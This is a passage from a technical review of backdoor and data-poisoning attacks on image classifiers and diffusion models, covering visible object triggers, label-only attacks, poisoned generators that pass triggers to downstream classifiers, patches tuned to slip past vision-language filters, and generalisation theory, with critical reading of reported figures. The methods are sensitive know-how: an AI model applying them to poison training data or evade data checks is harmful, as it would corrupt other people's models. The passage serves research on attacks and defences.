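Many of the image attacks, including those of Nguyen and Tran, Li and colleagues, Ning and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, use plain autoencoders or similar encoder-decoders. Doan and colleagues suggest an autoencoder or a U-Net, which is an encoder-decoder with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the compressed middle. None of these networks has a VAE's sampling step or KL term. The patch network of Salem and colleagues resembles a VAE's decoder because it starts from random numbers, but it has no encoder.

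A plain autoencoder gives an image the same trigger every time. A VAE would draw a new code on each run, so it could write many different triggers into the same image. If one failed or a filter rejected it, the attacker could try another. Salem and colleagues point out this advantage for their random patches. Overlap between the codes of different images could also help by making a new code more likely to decode to a usable pattern.

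However, sampling would make a hidden message less reliable. If the encoder of Li and colleagues stored one bit of its string as a code value of +1 or −1, a plain autoencoder would pass that value to the decoder unchanged. In a VAE with a standard deviation of 1, the sampled value would have the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.3 would cut this to about 0.04%, but would raise the KL penalty for that value from 0.5 to about 1.25.

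The overlap would also make it harder to tie a trigger to one image. Nguyen and Tran use a diversity loss to make the patterns for different images less alike, and a KL term would work against this by making the images' codes more alike.

The blur in VAE pictures could also expose the poisoned images or become the trigger itself, as may have happened with the denoising autoencoder. The attacker could avoid much of this problem by using the VAE to generate only the pattern and adding it to the original photograph. Even then, the victim model would have to learn a range of patterns for each picture, which might require more poisoned data.

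Sampling doesn't guarantee varied patterns either. If one pattern is enough to lower the loss, the decoder can learn to ignore the random part of the code, much as the patch network did on MNIST. Li and colleagues named VAEs as another way to make sample-specific triggers but left the experiment to future work.

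## Experiments with ordinary visible features and with poisoned image generators

Faint triggers often fail in front of a camera, as the noise trigger of Ning and colleagues did. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a clearly visible trigger that nobody would question, such as a flower next to a dog. Generative models can add such a feature to a picture or find one already in the training data.

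### Adding an object that fits the scene

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, use everyday objects as triggers. The attacker adds the object to some training images and changes their labels, which makes the attack, VSSC, a dirty-label attack. For example, an image of another dog breed with a red flower added is labelled "Maltese dog".

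To choose the object, the attacker gives a large language model the names of the dataset's classes and asks for common objects that would look natural with all of them. The attacker then tries each suggestion on a sample of images and keeps those that the editing software inserts well in more than half of the images. For FOOD-11, a set of photographs of 11 kinds of food, the language model suggested 14 objects, of which only nuts, strawberries, blueberries and herbs passed. The software inserted nuts well in 86% of the images, but ice cubes in only 5%.

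A diffusion model then edits each picture according to a text description of the object. The model determines the object's position, size and lighting, so the flower looks different in every image. Any red flower should work as a trigger in any picture of a dog, whereas each of Nguyen and Tran's triggers was meant to work on only one image.

Image editors sometimes leave the object out or draw it badly. The attacker therefore uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to check that the object is present and suits the scene. The attacker then regenerates or discards any image that fails. In tests with one classifier, this check raised the ASR by up to 10 percentage points, probably because the victim model can't learn anything about the trigger from images with a false label and no visible object.

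### Objects in files, on paper and in front of the camera

The table gives the ASR in three kinds of test. In the first, the diffusion model added the object to test images. In the second, Wang and colleagues printed such images and photographed the prints. In the third, they used photographs of real objects. The poison rate was 5% of the whole set for dogs and food and 1% for faces.

| Trigger | Task | Edited files | Photographed prints | Real objects |
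|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower | Dog breeds | 95.65% | 97.62% | 65.00% |
| Harness | Dog breeds | 89.69% | – | 61.00% |
| Nuts | Food | 93.91% | 93.33% | 60.00% |
| Strawberry | Food | 91.15% | – | 62.00% |
| Green glasses | Matching faces | 91.07% | 83.96% | 80.52% |
| Bandana | Matching faces | 98.98% | 94.47% | 91.64% |

On edited files, the objects had a slightly lower attack success rate (ASR) than the square patch of *BadNets*, whose ASR was above 99% on dogs and food. On photographed prints, the patch's ASR fell to 0% on dogs and 6.67% on food, while the flower and the nuts worked about as well as before.

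The print tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 41 successes in 42 images for the flower and 28 in 30 for the nuts. The 95% confidence intervals are about 87% to nearly 100% for the flower and about 78% to 99% for the nuts. Both lower bounds are far above the results for the patch.

Wang and colleagues also blurred, compressed and added noise to the image files, using the red flower trigger at a poison rate of 10%. VSSC kept the highest ASR overall in their results, which they report as curves. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers. A flower is still recognizable after a blur that can erase a pattern that changes each pixel only slightly.

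Real objects were a harder test. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) on about 100 photographs per object was 59% to 68% across two classifiers. It rose to 81% to 100% when the attacker poisoned 30% of the whole set.

In many of the earlier experiments, the victim model might have learned the generator's traces instead of the intended trigger. These real photographs contain no such traces, so the model must have learned something about flowers and harnesses themselves. The drop from 96% to 65% for the flower could mean that the model also relied partly on traces. However, printing and photographing an image should damage faint traces too, and this didn't lower the flower's ASR. The drop may instead have occurred because generated flowers resemble one another more than real ones do.

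The attack also worked on object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and label them. With 10% of the whole set poisoned, a real lemon or beach ball in the scene made about 98% of the boxes disappear. Making the detector call everything an aeroplane was harder, with an ASR of 70% for the lemon and 74% for the ball.

The number of poisoned images was large compared with the size of the target class. The dog dataset has 1,300 training images per breed, so a 5% poison rate adds 975 false Maltese images. The imbalance is much greater for faces, where the training set has about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people, or about 47 each, and a 1% poison rate gives one person about 5,000 false photographs.

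Some datasets have no object that suits every class. Wang and colleagues tested a dataset that mixed animals with vehicles. A red flower gave a high ASR in all classes but looked odd on some vehicles. A collar looked natural on the animals, but the attacker had to leave the vehicles out.

An ordinary object can also activate the backdoor by accident. An owner whose model labels many dogs wearing harnesses "Maltese dog" might investigate. Han and colleagues chose rare facial features partly because common ones contradict the poisoned labels during training. The same effect may explain why the harness was a less effective trigger than the flower, although Wang and colleagues did not count how often either object appeared in the original photographs.

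### Using a feature already in the data

In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker hired to label the training data, who can see the images but change only the labels. The attacker finds a feature that some of the images share, such as a certain background colour, and gives those images the target label. Researchers call this a clean-image attack. It is the opposite of a clean-label attack, which alters the images but leaves their labels correct.

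Earlier clean-image attacks lowered clean accuracy noticeably. If 10% of the training images have the chosen feature and the attacker relabels them all, about 10% of ordinary test images will have the feature too. The victim model will assign these to the target class, which is wrong for nine out of ten of them in a dataset with ten equal classes, so clean accuracy falls by about 9 percentage points. The attacker can reduce the damage only by relabelling fewer images, but then the victim model has to learn the feature from very few examples.

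Xu and colleagues therefore look for a feature that exists in the training images, is easy to distinguish from its absence, and is irrelevant to the classifier's ordinary task. They call their attack GCB.

A variant of the GAN finds the feature. Its generator $G$ takes a real image $x$ and a switch $c$, which is either 0 or 1, and returns a new version of the image. After training, the version with $c = 1$ has the feature and the version with $c = 0$ does not. Nobody tells the network which feature to use. The loss is

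$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The GAN loss handles existence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(x, c))\right)\right].$$

As in any GAN, the discriminator $D$ is trained to lower this loss and the generator is trained to raise it. If the generator added a feature that no real image has, such as a purple grid, the discriminator could use it to detect the fakes. The generator therefore has to use a feature that occurs in the data.

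The information loss handles separability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\left[\log Q(c \mid G(x, c))\right].$$

Here $Q$ is a third network, which takes a generated image and estimates how the switch was set. If the two versions look the same, $Q$ can do no better than assign the right answer a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If they differ so clearly that $Q$ assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Training the generator to reduce this loss therefore pushes it to make the two versions as different as the discriminator allows.

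The networks receive each image's true class $y$ along with the image, and the switch is set independently of the class. The discriminator can then check whether a generated "cat" looks like a real cat, whichever way the switch is set. This discourages the generator from using a difference such as "more like a dog", which would interfere with the classifier's task. The training objective therefore has no separate term for keeping the difference irrelevant to that task.

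After training, $Q$ scores the real training images, and the attacker gives the highest-scoring ones the target label. At a poison rate of 0.5%, this means 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. To activate the backdoor, the attacker passes an image through $G$ with the switch at 1. The attacker therefore needs the generator at test time, as in the latent-shift attack of Han and colleagues.

### What the label-only attack achieved

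Averaged over six datasets, GCB had an ASR of 92.1% at a poison rate of 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. The baseline needed a poison rate of 10% to reach an ASR of 50.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Both drops are close to the poison rate, as expected from the argument about shared features. Clean accuracy falls less with GCB because it relabels a twentieth as many images.

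Xu and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the ASR at two poison rates.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-100, 0.5% | CIFAR-100, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the GAN loss | 4.14% | 1.90% | 1.80% | 0.45% |
| Without the information loss | 11.4% | 2.87% | 8.12% | 1.34% |
| Without the true classes | 93.1% | 85.3% | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| Complete | 100.0% | 98.5% | 92.1% | 45.9% |

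Without the GAN loss, the generator learned to fool $Q$ with patterns that real images don't contain, so relabelling real images couldn't teach the victim model to respond to them. Without the information loss, Xu and colleagues had to choose a feature themselves. They picked darkness and relabelled the darkest images, but the results were poor.

Removing the true classes had less effect on the ASR, the only measure in the table. Xu and colleagues don't give clean accuracy for this test, although protecting it is the main purpose of irrelevance. They mention that without the true classes, the generator became more likely to produce uniform features.

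The published figures are not always consistent. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues give 97.9% in their introduction, at a poison rate of 0.5% "per source class", but 100.0% at 0.5% in the table. They also say the attack succeeds at rates as low as 0.1%, which is true for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100.

GCB can succeed even when the attacker labels only part of the data. With access to 10% of the training set, it had an ASR of 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100. FLIP, an earlier attack that also changes only labels, reached 20.4% and 1.3%. The victim model also learned GCB's feature quickly. The ASR reached nearly 100% after four passes through the data, while *BadNets* took 11 passes.

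Xu and colleagues tested the attack against common distortions by compressing, shifting or recolouring CIFAR-10 test images. The attack success rate stayed above 98%, while clean accuracy fell to between 78% and 85%.

On tasks where one picture can have several labels, GCB was weaker. Its ASR on one such dataset was 67.5%, while CIB, an attack designed for that kind of task, reached 87.5%. But CIB did more harm to ordinary performance. Average precision on the class whose images the attack relabelled was 74.8% with CIB and 93.5% with GCB.

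GCB gives clearer evidence of a learned backdoor than many attacks with generated images. No training image passes through the generator, so the victim model can't have learned to associate the generator's traces with the target label. The generator's training doesn't involve the target class either, so the altered images are unlikely to make an unpoisoned model predict that class. The ASR also rises with the poison rate, from 45.9% at a rate of 0.1% to 96.7% at 1% on CIFAR-100.

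### Generators that pass the poison on

In the attacks above, the attacker makes or labels the poisoned examples. InvLBA also puts poisoned synthetic images into the victim's data. An attacker can instead tamper with the public diffusion model that the victim uses to generate extra training images. If that model adds a hidden trigger to some of its images, every classifier trained on them may learn the backdoor, even though the attacker never touches the classifier's data.

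The trigger has to get through the generator, and most current generators make this difficult. In Stable Diffusion, every picture comes out of the VAE's decoder. If $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder, even a diffusion model that makes no mistakes can do no better with a triggered image $x$ than roughly

$$\bar{x} = D(E(x)).$$

In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the VAE compresses an image into a code with one forty-eighth as many numbers as the image has colour values. The VAE keeps shapes and colours well but loses fine detail, and many invisible triggers consist of fine detail. A pattern that the decoder can't produce will never appear in the victim's training images.

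Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, identify two further obstacles. A diffusion model removes noise step by step, which favours smooth pictures, so it may remove a faint trigger as noise. A model already trained on a very large collection of images also has difficulty learning a new fine pattern from a small dataset.

### Correctly labelled images with a hidden trigger

The Data-Chain Backdoor is a clean-label attack, so the poisoned images have correct labels. The attacker adds a trigger to images of the target class and trains a diffusion model on them together with clean images of the other classes. When a user later asks for the target class by its ordinary name, the model generates correct pictures of that class that contain the trigger.

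Lu and colleagues first trained a small diffusion model on CIFAR-10 from scratch, used it to generate as many images as the real dataset contained, and trained a classifier on both sets. They tested five triggers: the faint stripes of the earlier SIG attack, Turner and colleagues' patch, Narcissus, COMBAT, and U-COMBAT, their own variant of COMBAT. The table compares poisoning the real data directly with poisoning through the generator. The rates are shares of the classifier's whole training set. To reach 5% through the generator, the attacker put the trigger on all the target-class images in the generator's training data, and to reach 2.5%, on half of them.

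| Trigger | Direct, 5% | Through generator, 5% | Direct, 2.5% | Through generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| Turner and colleagues | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.72% | 79.80% | 93.28% | 65.22% |

The diffusion model reproduced the simple stripes and the patch well when every target-class image carried them, but the more detailed triggers lost between 18 and 36 percentage points. This model worked directly on pixels, so the loss must come from how it learns and reproduces the pattern, not from a VAE.

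When only half the target-class images carried the trigger, the ASR fell much further than with direct poisoning. Lu and colleagues explain that the diffusion model then learned from a mixture of images with and without the trigger, so it generated the trigger less consistently. The attacker in these tests controlled the generator's entire training, so an attacker who can place only a few images in someone else's diffusion training data would probably do worse still.

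A user would not have noticed the poisoning from clean accuracy, which rose slightly from 93.8% with real images alone to between 94.15% and 94.58% with the poisoned synthetic images added.

### Getting a faint trigger through the VAE

Larger images required a latent diffusion model. Lu and colleagues used ten classes from ImageNet and tested SIG and U-COMBAT. When they trained the generator from scratch, the attack success rate was 66.8% for SIG and 51.6% for U-COMBAT. With direct poisoning, it was 75.6% for SIG and 74.5% for U-COMBAT.

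Training such a generator from scratch is expensive, so an attacker would more likely adapt a published one. When Lu and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, the ASR was 63.7% for SIG and 46.5% for U-COMBAT. These figures look close to those for training from scratch, but the tests differed. With the adapted generator, they used stronger triggers at test time than in the poisoned images, two and a half times as strong for U-COMBAT.

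U-COMBAT exists because the original COMBAT trigger barely survived this process. COMBAT's network makes a separate fine pattern for each image. Lu and colleagues train that network so that its pattern $\delta$ still works after blurring, which serves as a cheap imitation of the VAE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(x + \delta) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(x + B(\delta)).$$

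Here $B$ is the blur, $\beta$ sets its weight, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when a surrogate model assigns the image to the target class. They then average the patterns made for many target-class images into one. The average is not tailored to each picture, but the diffusion model can learn it more easily.

They also made two changes to the diffusion model's training. They added a penalty for treating clean and triggered images too similarly, and they kept training the model on clean images of all the other classes. The ASR was 2.5% with none of these measures and 46.5% with all of them. It was 26.4% without the more robust trigger and 38.7% without the penalty.

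Leaving out the clean images of other classes lowered the ASR to 0.2%, because the trigger then appeared in pictures of every class and no longer indicated the target. The classifier in this test had not learned to link the U-COMBAT trigger with the target class, and the trigger almost never worked. The 46.5% ASR must therefore come mainly from the poisoned images rather than from the trigger's tuning on a surrogate, which might have let it fool an unpoisoned model as well.

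The attack can also affect users who have very little real data. Lu and colleagues used only synthetic CIFAR-10 images to train a simple classifier on features from a frozen network. The ASR reached 60.3% with SIG and 64.5% with U-COMBAT.

### One generator, many infected classifiers

In *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) present Eidolon, a dirty-label attack in which the victim unknowingly supplies the false labels. If the target class is "cat", the infected model normally draws a cat when a user asks for one, but sometimes it draws a dog with a trigger patch, and the user labels the picture "cat". Wording that users might type on their own can trigger this, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after publishing the model.

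A dog among the cats is an obvious error, and a careful user might run automatic checks for it. The attacker therefore optimises the patch until an image-recognition model classifies the picture as a cat. The patch works much like an adversarial perturbation, but is visible and covers 6% to 11% of the image.

A patch that fools the recognition model when the attacker pastes it onto a picture can fail after the VAE's decoder redraws it with slightly different details. Eidolon avoids this by including the VAE in the optimisation, so the attacker tunes the patch as it will look after decoding.

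Al Nahian and colleagues tested how much this contributes. They used BLIP, a vision-language model, to remove synthetic images that didn't appear to match their labels, then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the rest.

| Trigger | Triggered images that passed BLIP | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 0.50% | 3.36% |
| Optimised without the VAE | 0.60% | 3.50% |
| Optimised with the VAE | 97.22% | 99.76% |

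The low ASRs are mostly due to the filter. If the generator produced 500 poisoned images, BLIP would keep only two or three if the trigger were the plain patch, and about 486 if it were the fully optimised one. The classifier could hardly learn a backdoor from three images. The experiment shows that a trigger must survive the VAE to get past this check. The original *BadNets* results suggest that a plain patch might do well against a user who checks nothing, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

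In the main experiments, a user has few real images and adds synthetic ones. For CIFAR-10, the user had 4,000 real images and added 10,000 from the infected generator. In one series of tests, the attack success rate averaged 98.51% across seven classifiers, and clean accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than with the real images alone.

On CIFAR-100, the ASR was between 94.67% and 98.22% for the nine classes that the attacker had used to make poisoned images, and between 69.45% and 91.23% across all classes. The second measure is closer to the usual meaning of ASR. Its values are still high, considering that the victim models' training data had no images with the trigger from about 90 of the classes. The classifiers were weak, and one had a clean accuracy of only 40% with real data and 49% with synthetic data added. All these ASRs are medians over ten versions of the trigger, so they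 don't show the ASR of the worst version.

The attack needs few poisoned images. When the wording that activates it appeared in 0.5% of the requests for CIFAR-10 pictures, the ASR was 50.26%. The ASR rose to 83.53% at 1% and 94.21% at 2%. This increase also suggests that the classifiers learned the trigger from the poisoned data, because if the optimised patch fooled every classifier on its own, the ASR would be high regardless of the share of poisoned images.

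Most of these tests used an early version of Stable Diffusion. A later version with a similar design gave an ASR of 97.37%. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different design, gave 91.30%, but Al Nahian and colleagues tested it on only one pair of classes, using birds that the classifier was meant to label as cats. Some of its pictures also looked grainy.

On larger images, Eidolon has much higher ASRs than the Data-Chain Backdoor. False labels probably explain much of the difference, since they force the classifier to rely on the trigger. Eidolon's patch is also far more conspicuous than a faint pattern. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes another poisoned diffusion model whose images passed a backdoor on to classifiers, including classifiers of traffic signs.

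### A weaker kind of evidence

Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, also describe a poisoned generator, but they don't train a classifier on its images and so report no attack success rate. Their generator takes an existing picture and random numbers as input and produces a new version of the picture. During training, another network adds small disturbances to some of the pictures.

To look for a backdoor, Faisal and Jhuma put a small square in the corner of an input picture $x$ and measured how much the output changed in that corner:

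$$\Delta I = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(G(x_{\text{trig}}) - G(x)\right)_{\text{patch}}\right].$$

The average shift in pixel values was 0.0236. Pixel values in this system run from −1 to 1, so this is about 1.2% of the full range, or 3 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Faisal and Jhuma consider this confirmation of a subtle but consistent backdoor.

The measurement shows that the generator's output depends slightly on its input, which is true of any generator that redraws a picture. If a harmless generator copied its input perfectly and the square brightened the corner by 0.5, $\Delta I$ would be 0.5, more than 20 times the reported value. Faisal and Jhuma don't report the shift for a generator trained without the disturbances, which they would need for comparison before attributing the shift to poisoning.

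The square is also a strange choice of test trigger. The disturbances in the training they describe are faint and spread over the whole picture, so it isn't clear how the generator could have learned to respond to a square in the corner. They also argue that the poison survives when Stable Diffusion reworks the generator's pictures, but they support this only with example images, not measurements. A direct test would be to train one classifier on those images and another on images from a clean generator, then compare how they respond to the square.

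## Theory of why these triggers are learned

In a clean-label attack, all the triggered images in the training data come from the target class. Every poisoned image might be a bird labelled "bird", yet the attacker needs the model to classify a triggered dog as a bird. Fitting the training data well doesn't guarantee that. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions under which it does, and Xiang and colleagues based their case for InvLBA, the latent-shift attack, on this result. A separate theory from 2026 addresses where triggered images should lie relative to clean ones in dirty-label attacks.

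### A limit on how often the trigger fails

Yu and colleagues proved two generalization bounds, which limit a model's errors on new data in terms of how well it fits its training data. One covers clean images:

$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{4 - 2\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\,(\text{training error}) + (\text{terms that shrink as the training set grows}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the poison rate as a share of the target class. At 20% the multiplier is 4.5, so with a training error of 1%, the clean error is at most 4.5% plus the shrinking terms. The multiplier is 4 without poison, so poisoning loosens this guarantee only slightly.

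The other bound covers triggered images and holds only if the trigger meets three conditions. Let $f$ be the victim model, $g$ a model trained on clean data, $c$ the target class and $P(x)$ the pattern that the trigger adds to image $x$. A subscript $c$ marks the probability a model gives to the target class. The conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \text{ in class } c}\left[g_c(x + P(x))\right] \le \epsilon,$$

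$$\Pr\left(P(x) \in A \mid y \neq c\right) \le \lambda \Pr\left(P(x) \in A \mid y = c\right) \text{ for every set of patterns } A,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\left|(f_c - g_c)(P(x)) - (f_c - g_c)(x + P(x))\right|\,\right] \le \tau.$$

The condition on $\epsilon$ requires that adding the trigger to images of the target class lower a clean model's confidence in that class. This formalizes Turner and colleagues' idea that images that are hard to classify make a model rely on the trigger.

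The condition on $\lambda$ requires the patterns on other classes to resemble those on the target class. A single fixed pattern gives $\lambda = 1$. If some pattern appears on dogs but never on birds, no finite $\lambda$ is large enough, so the bound gives no guarantee. This is probably true of triggers like Nguyen and Tran's, which depend closely on the picture.

In the condition on $\tau$, the difference $f_c - g_c$ is how much poisoning has raised confidence in the target class. This difference must be about the same for the pattern alone as for the pattern on top of a picture.

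If all three hold, then with high probability

$$\text{failure rate} \le \lambda \cdot O\left(\epsilon + \tau + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) + \frac{\bar{L} + R}{\alpha} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha N}}\right).$$

The failure rate is the share of triggered images that the victim model does not assign to the target class. It is close to 1 minus the ASR, but includes images that already belonged to the target class. $\bar{L}$ is the average training loss. Dividing it by $\alpha$ covers the case where all of the loss falls on the few poisoned images. $R$ measures how easily networks of this size can fit random labels, $N$ is the number of training images, and $\delta$ allows for unlucky samples. More data shrinks $R$ and the square root, but not $\epsilon$, $\tau$ or $\lambda - 1$, which depend on the trigger.

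Yu and colleagues also explain the idea informally. Networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones. An attacker can mark only a few images, so the trigger has to disrupt their ordinary content enough that recognising them becomes a separate task, which the clean images don't help with. The model then learns the pattern, and because the pattern looks alike on all classes, what the model has learned also applies to images of dogs.

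The condition on $\tau$ is the hardest to check. Yu and colleagues connect it to shortcuts, patterns so simple that a linear classifier can use them to separate marked images from unmarked ones. Their proof that a shortcut keeps $\tau$ small assumes that the difference between the victim and the clean model responds to shortcuts in a regular way. They show that this assumption holds for linear functions and simple variants, but they don't show it for deep networks. They also acknowledge that the bound doesn't account for the training process.

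### Testing the conditions

To check the theory, Yu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 10% of the target class, with several kinds of pattern. They checked the condition on $\epsilon$ by measuring a clean model's loss on triggered images, and the condition on $\tau$ by measuring the loss of a small network trained to tell triggered images from clean ones. They seem to count target-class images in the attack success rate, so an attack with no effect would score about 10%.

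| Pattern | Largest change (out of 255) | Clean model's loss (theory favours high) | Shortcut loss (theory favours low) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, same for all images | 16 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Adversarial noise | 16 | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Shortcut | 16 | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Adversarial noise plus shortcut | 16 | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |
| Random noise, same for all images | 32 | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |
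| Adversarial noise | 32 | 16.38 | 0.35 | 80% |
| Shortcut | 32 | 4.22 | 0.00001 | 93% |

The combined pattern, which was designed from the theory, has a shortcut in the upper left corner and adversarial noise everywhere else. Among the faint patterns, neither the shortcut nor the noise had much effect alone, but together they reached 93%. This is good evidence that the conditions work jointly.

These results are also evidence against using the clean model's loss to predict the ASR. Faint adversarial noise had the highest loss in its group but one of the lowest ASRs. Among the stronger patterns, random noise had a higher ASR than adversarial noise with less than half the loss. The conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary. Adversarial noise varies a great deal between images, contrary to the condition on $\lambda$, but still reached an ASR of 80% at the higher strength.

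*Checkerboard* (2026) needs no clean model or data. Its clean-label pattern comes from a formula based on the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between the averages of clean and triggered images with the spread within each group. This approach is closer to the shortcut idea than to the hard-image idea.

### Why pixel triggers do worse on generated images

Xiang and colleagues use the bound to explain why pixel triggers lose strength on generated images. They argue that $\epsilon$ must be the root cause because it is the only trigger-related term that depends on whether the images are natural or generated. They call $\epsilon$ adversarial perturbation sensitivity and define it as a clean model's average confidence in the target class on triggered images of that class. The name is confusing because a higher value means that the trigger disturbs the model less.

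The table lists their sensitivity figures beside the ASR. They don't name the pixel attack used for the sensitivity figures, so the pixel ASRs are those of COMBAT, their main example.

| Poisoned images and trigger | Sensitivity, ImageNet-10-S | ASR, ImageNet-10-S | Sensitivity, Pets | ASR, Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, pixel trigger | 0.33 | 40.89% | 0.29 | 18.08% |
| Generated, pixel trigger | 0.45 | 14.89% | 0.30 | 4.40% |
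| Generated, latent trigger | 0.38 | 72.44% | 0.23 | 69.12% |

For the pixel triggers, the ASR falls as sensitivity rises on both datasets, as the theory predicts. But something other than sensitivity must matter a good deal. On Pets, the ASR falls by three quarters while sensitivity rises by 0.01. On ImageNet-10-S, the latent trigger has a higher sensitivity and a much higher ASR than the pixel trigger on natural images.

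The claim that only $\epsilon$ depends on the images is doubtful too. The conditions on $\lambda$ and $\tau$ also involve the patterns and responses that particular images produce, and COMBAT adds a different pattern to each image. The number of poisoned images also changes, from 20 to about 100 in ImageNet-10-S.

The proof by Yu and colleagues includes explicit constants, which make it possible to compare these effects. With $\lambda = 1$ and $n$ poisoned images, the bound is at least

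$$2\epsilon + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.66 + 0.86 = 1.52 for pixel triggers on natural images, 0.90 + 0.38 = 1.28 for pixel triggers on generated images, and 0.76 + 0.38 = 1.14 for InvLBA. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in all three cases. It is also highest for natural images, even though COMBAT did better on them than on generated ones.

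Even a useful upper bound couldn't establish a cause, since raising the limit on a failure rate doesn't raise the failure rate. A simpler explanation for the pixel attacks' failure on augmented data may be that the training and test images come from different distributions, whereas the theorem assumes they come from the same one. In these attacks, the victim model learns the trigger on generated pictures and is then, presumably, tested on natural photographs that contain it. InvLBA avoids this mismatch because its poisoned training images and triggered test images both come from the generator. Xiang and colleagues mention a shift between generated and natural images when they explain why they tuned their trigger on the originals, but they don't consider it as a reason for the pixel attacks' failure.

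A better test would apply triggers with different sensitivities to the same images and hold everything else fixed. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest, and its ASR did not follow the clean model's loss.

### A trigger trained in the opposite direction

The bound calls for a clean model with low confidence in the target class, but InvLBA's search rewards high confidence in that class from a surrogate on images of every class. If the search succeeded completely and clean models behaved like the surrogate, $\epsilon$ would be close to 1. Xiang and colleagues don't discuss this conflict.

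The two demands may conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different images. With ten equally sized classes, 90% of the images in the search are outside the target class, while $\epsilon$ covers only images inside it. A trigger could push dogs toward "bird" and birds away from it. However, the search does not reward pushing birds away, and the target-class images in the search penalise it.

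The theorem that Xiang and colleagues prove for clean accuracy makes the problem harder to avoid. It adapts the clean-image bound to

$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{4 - 2\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\,(\xi + 2\eta) + (\text{terms that shrink with more data}),$$

where $\xi$ is the surrogate's error on the poisoned training set and $\eta$ limits how far the victim's outputs differ from the surrogate's. They argue that $\xi$ is near zero when the trigger search goes well, which means that the surrogate confidently assigns the poisoned images to the target class. Their explanation of the ASR needs a clean model to be unsure about those same images. Both can be true only if the surrogate and the clean model disagree sharply.

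They also conclude that the clean error approaches zero as the dataset grows. This requires $\xi$ and $\eta$ to be near zero already, because more data shrinks only the other terms. For $\eta$, they argue that some setting of the victim's weights would match the surrogate, but training may not find that setting.

### Where triggered images should lie

*DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) uses a different idealisation, a Bayes-optimal victim model that outputs the exact probability of each class in the poisoned data for every possible image. The attack is dirty-label, and its poison rate $\rho$ is measured as a share of the whole set.

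Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean images around $x$, $q(x)$ the density of triggered ones, and $\mu(x)$ the probability of the target class in clean data. The victim's probability for the target class is then

$$\mu_{\text{poison}}(x) = \mu(x) + s(x)\left(1 - \mu(x)\right), \qquad s(x) = \frac{\rho\, q(x)}{(1 - \rho)\, p(x) + \rho\, q(x)}.$$

The quantity $s(x)$ is the poisoned share of the training data around $x$. The attacker wants it near 0 wherever clean images lie, to preserve clean accuracy, and near 1 wherever triggered images lie, to get a high ASR. Both conditions hold when the two groups don't overlap, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the best triggers move images into regions where clean data are sparse.

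Suppose the poison rate is 1% and $\mu(x)$ is 0. Where clean and triggered images are equally dense, the victim gives the target class a probability of 1%. The probability is about 50% where clean images are a hundred times sparser than triggered ones, and 99% where they are ten thousand times sparser.

The argument applies to conspicuous triggers as well as subtle ones. Few ordinary photographs have a bright square in the same corner as the *BadNets* patch, so adding the patch already moves images to a region where clean data are almost absent, and a Bayes-optimal model would learn the trigger perfectly.

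The argument also does not cover clean-label attacks. In these attacks, a triggered dog appears in neither the clean nor the poisoned training data, so both densities are zero and the formula gives no result. The model's output for such an image depends on how it generalises, which the three conditions of Yu and colleagues address.

### The experiments on sparse regions

DSA trains a network to add a different pattern to each image, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. A second network updates its estimate of the ratio of clean to triggered density as the patterns change. The ASR was between 97.8% and 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and the 200-class TinyImageNet, with 0.5% to 5% of the whole set poisoned. *BadNets* scored between 96.1% and 100%, which is consistent with the argument.

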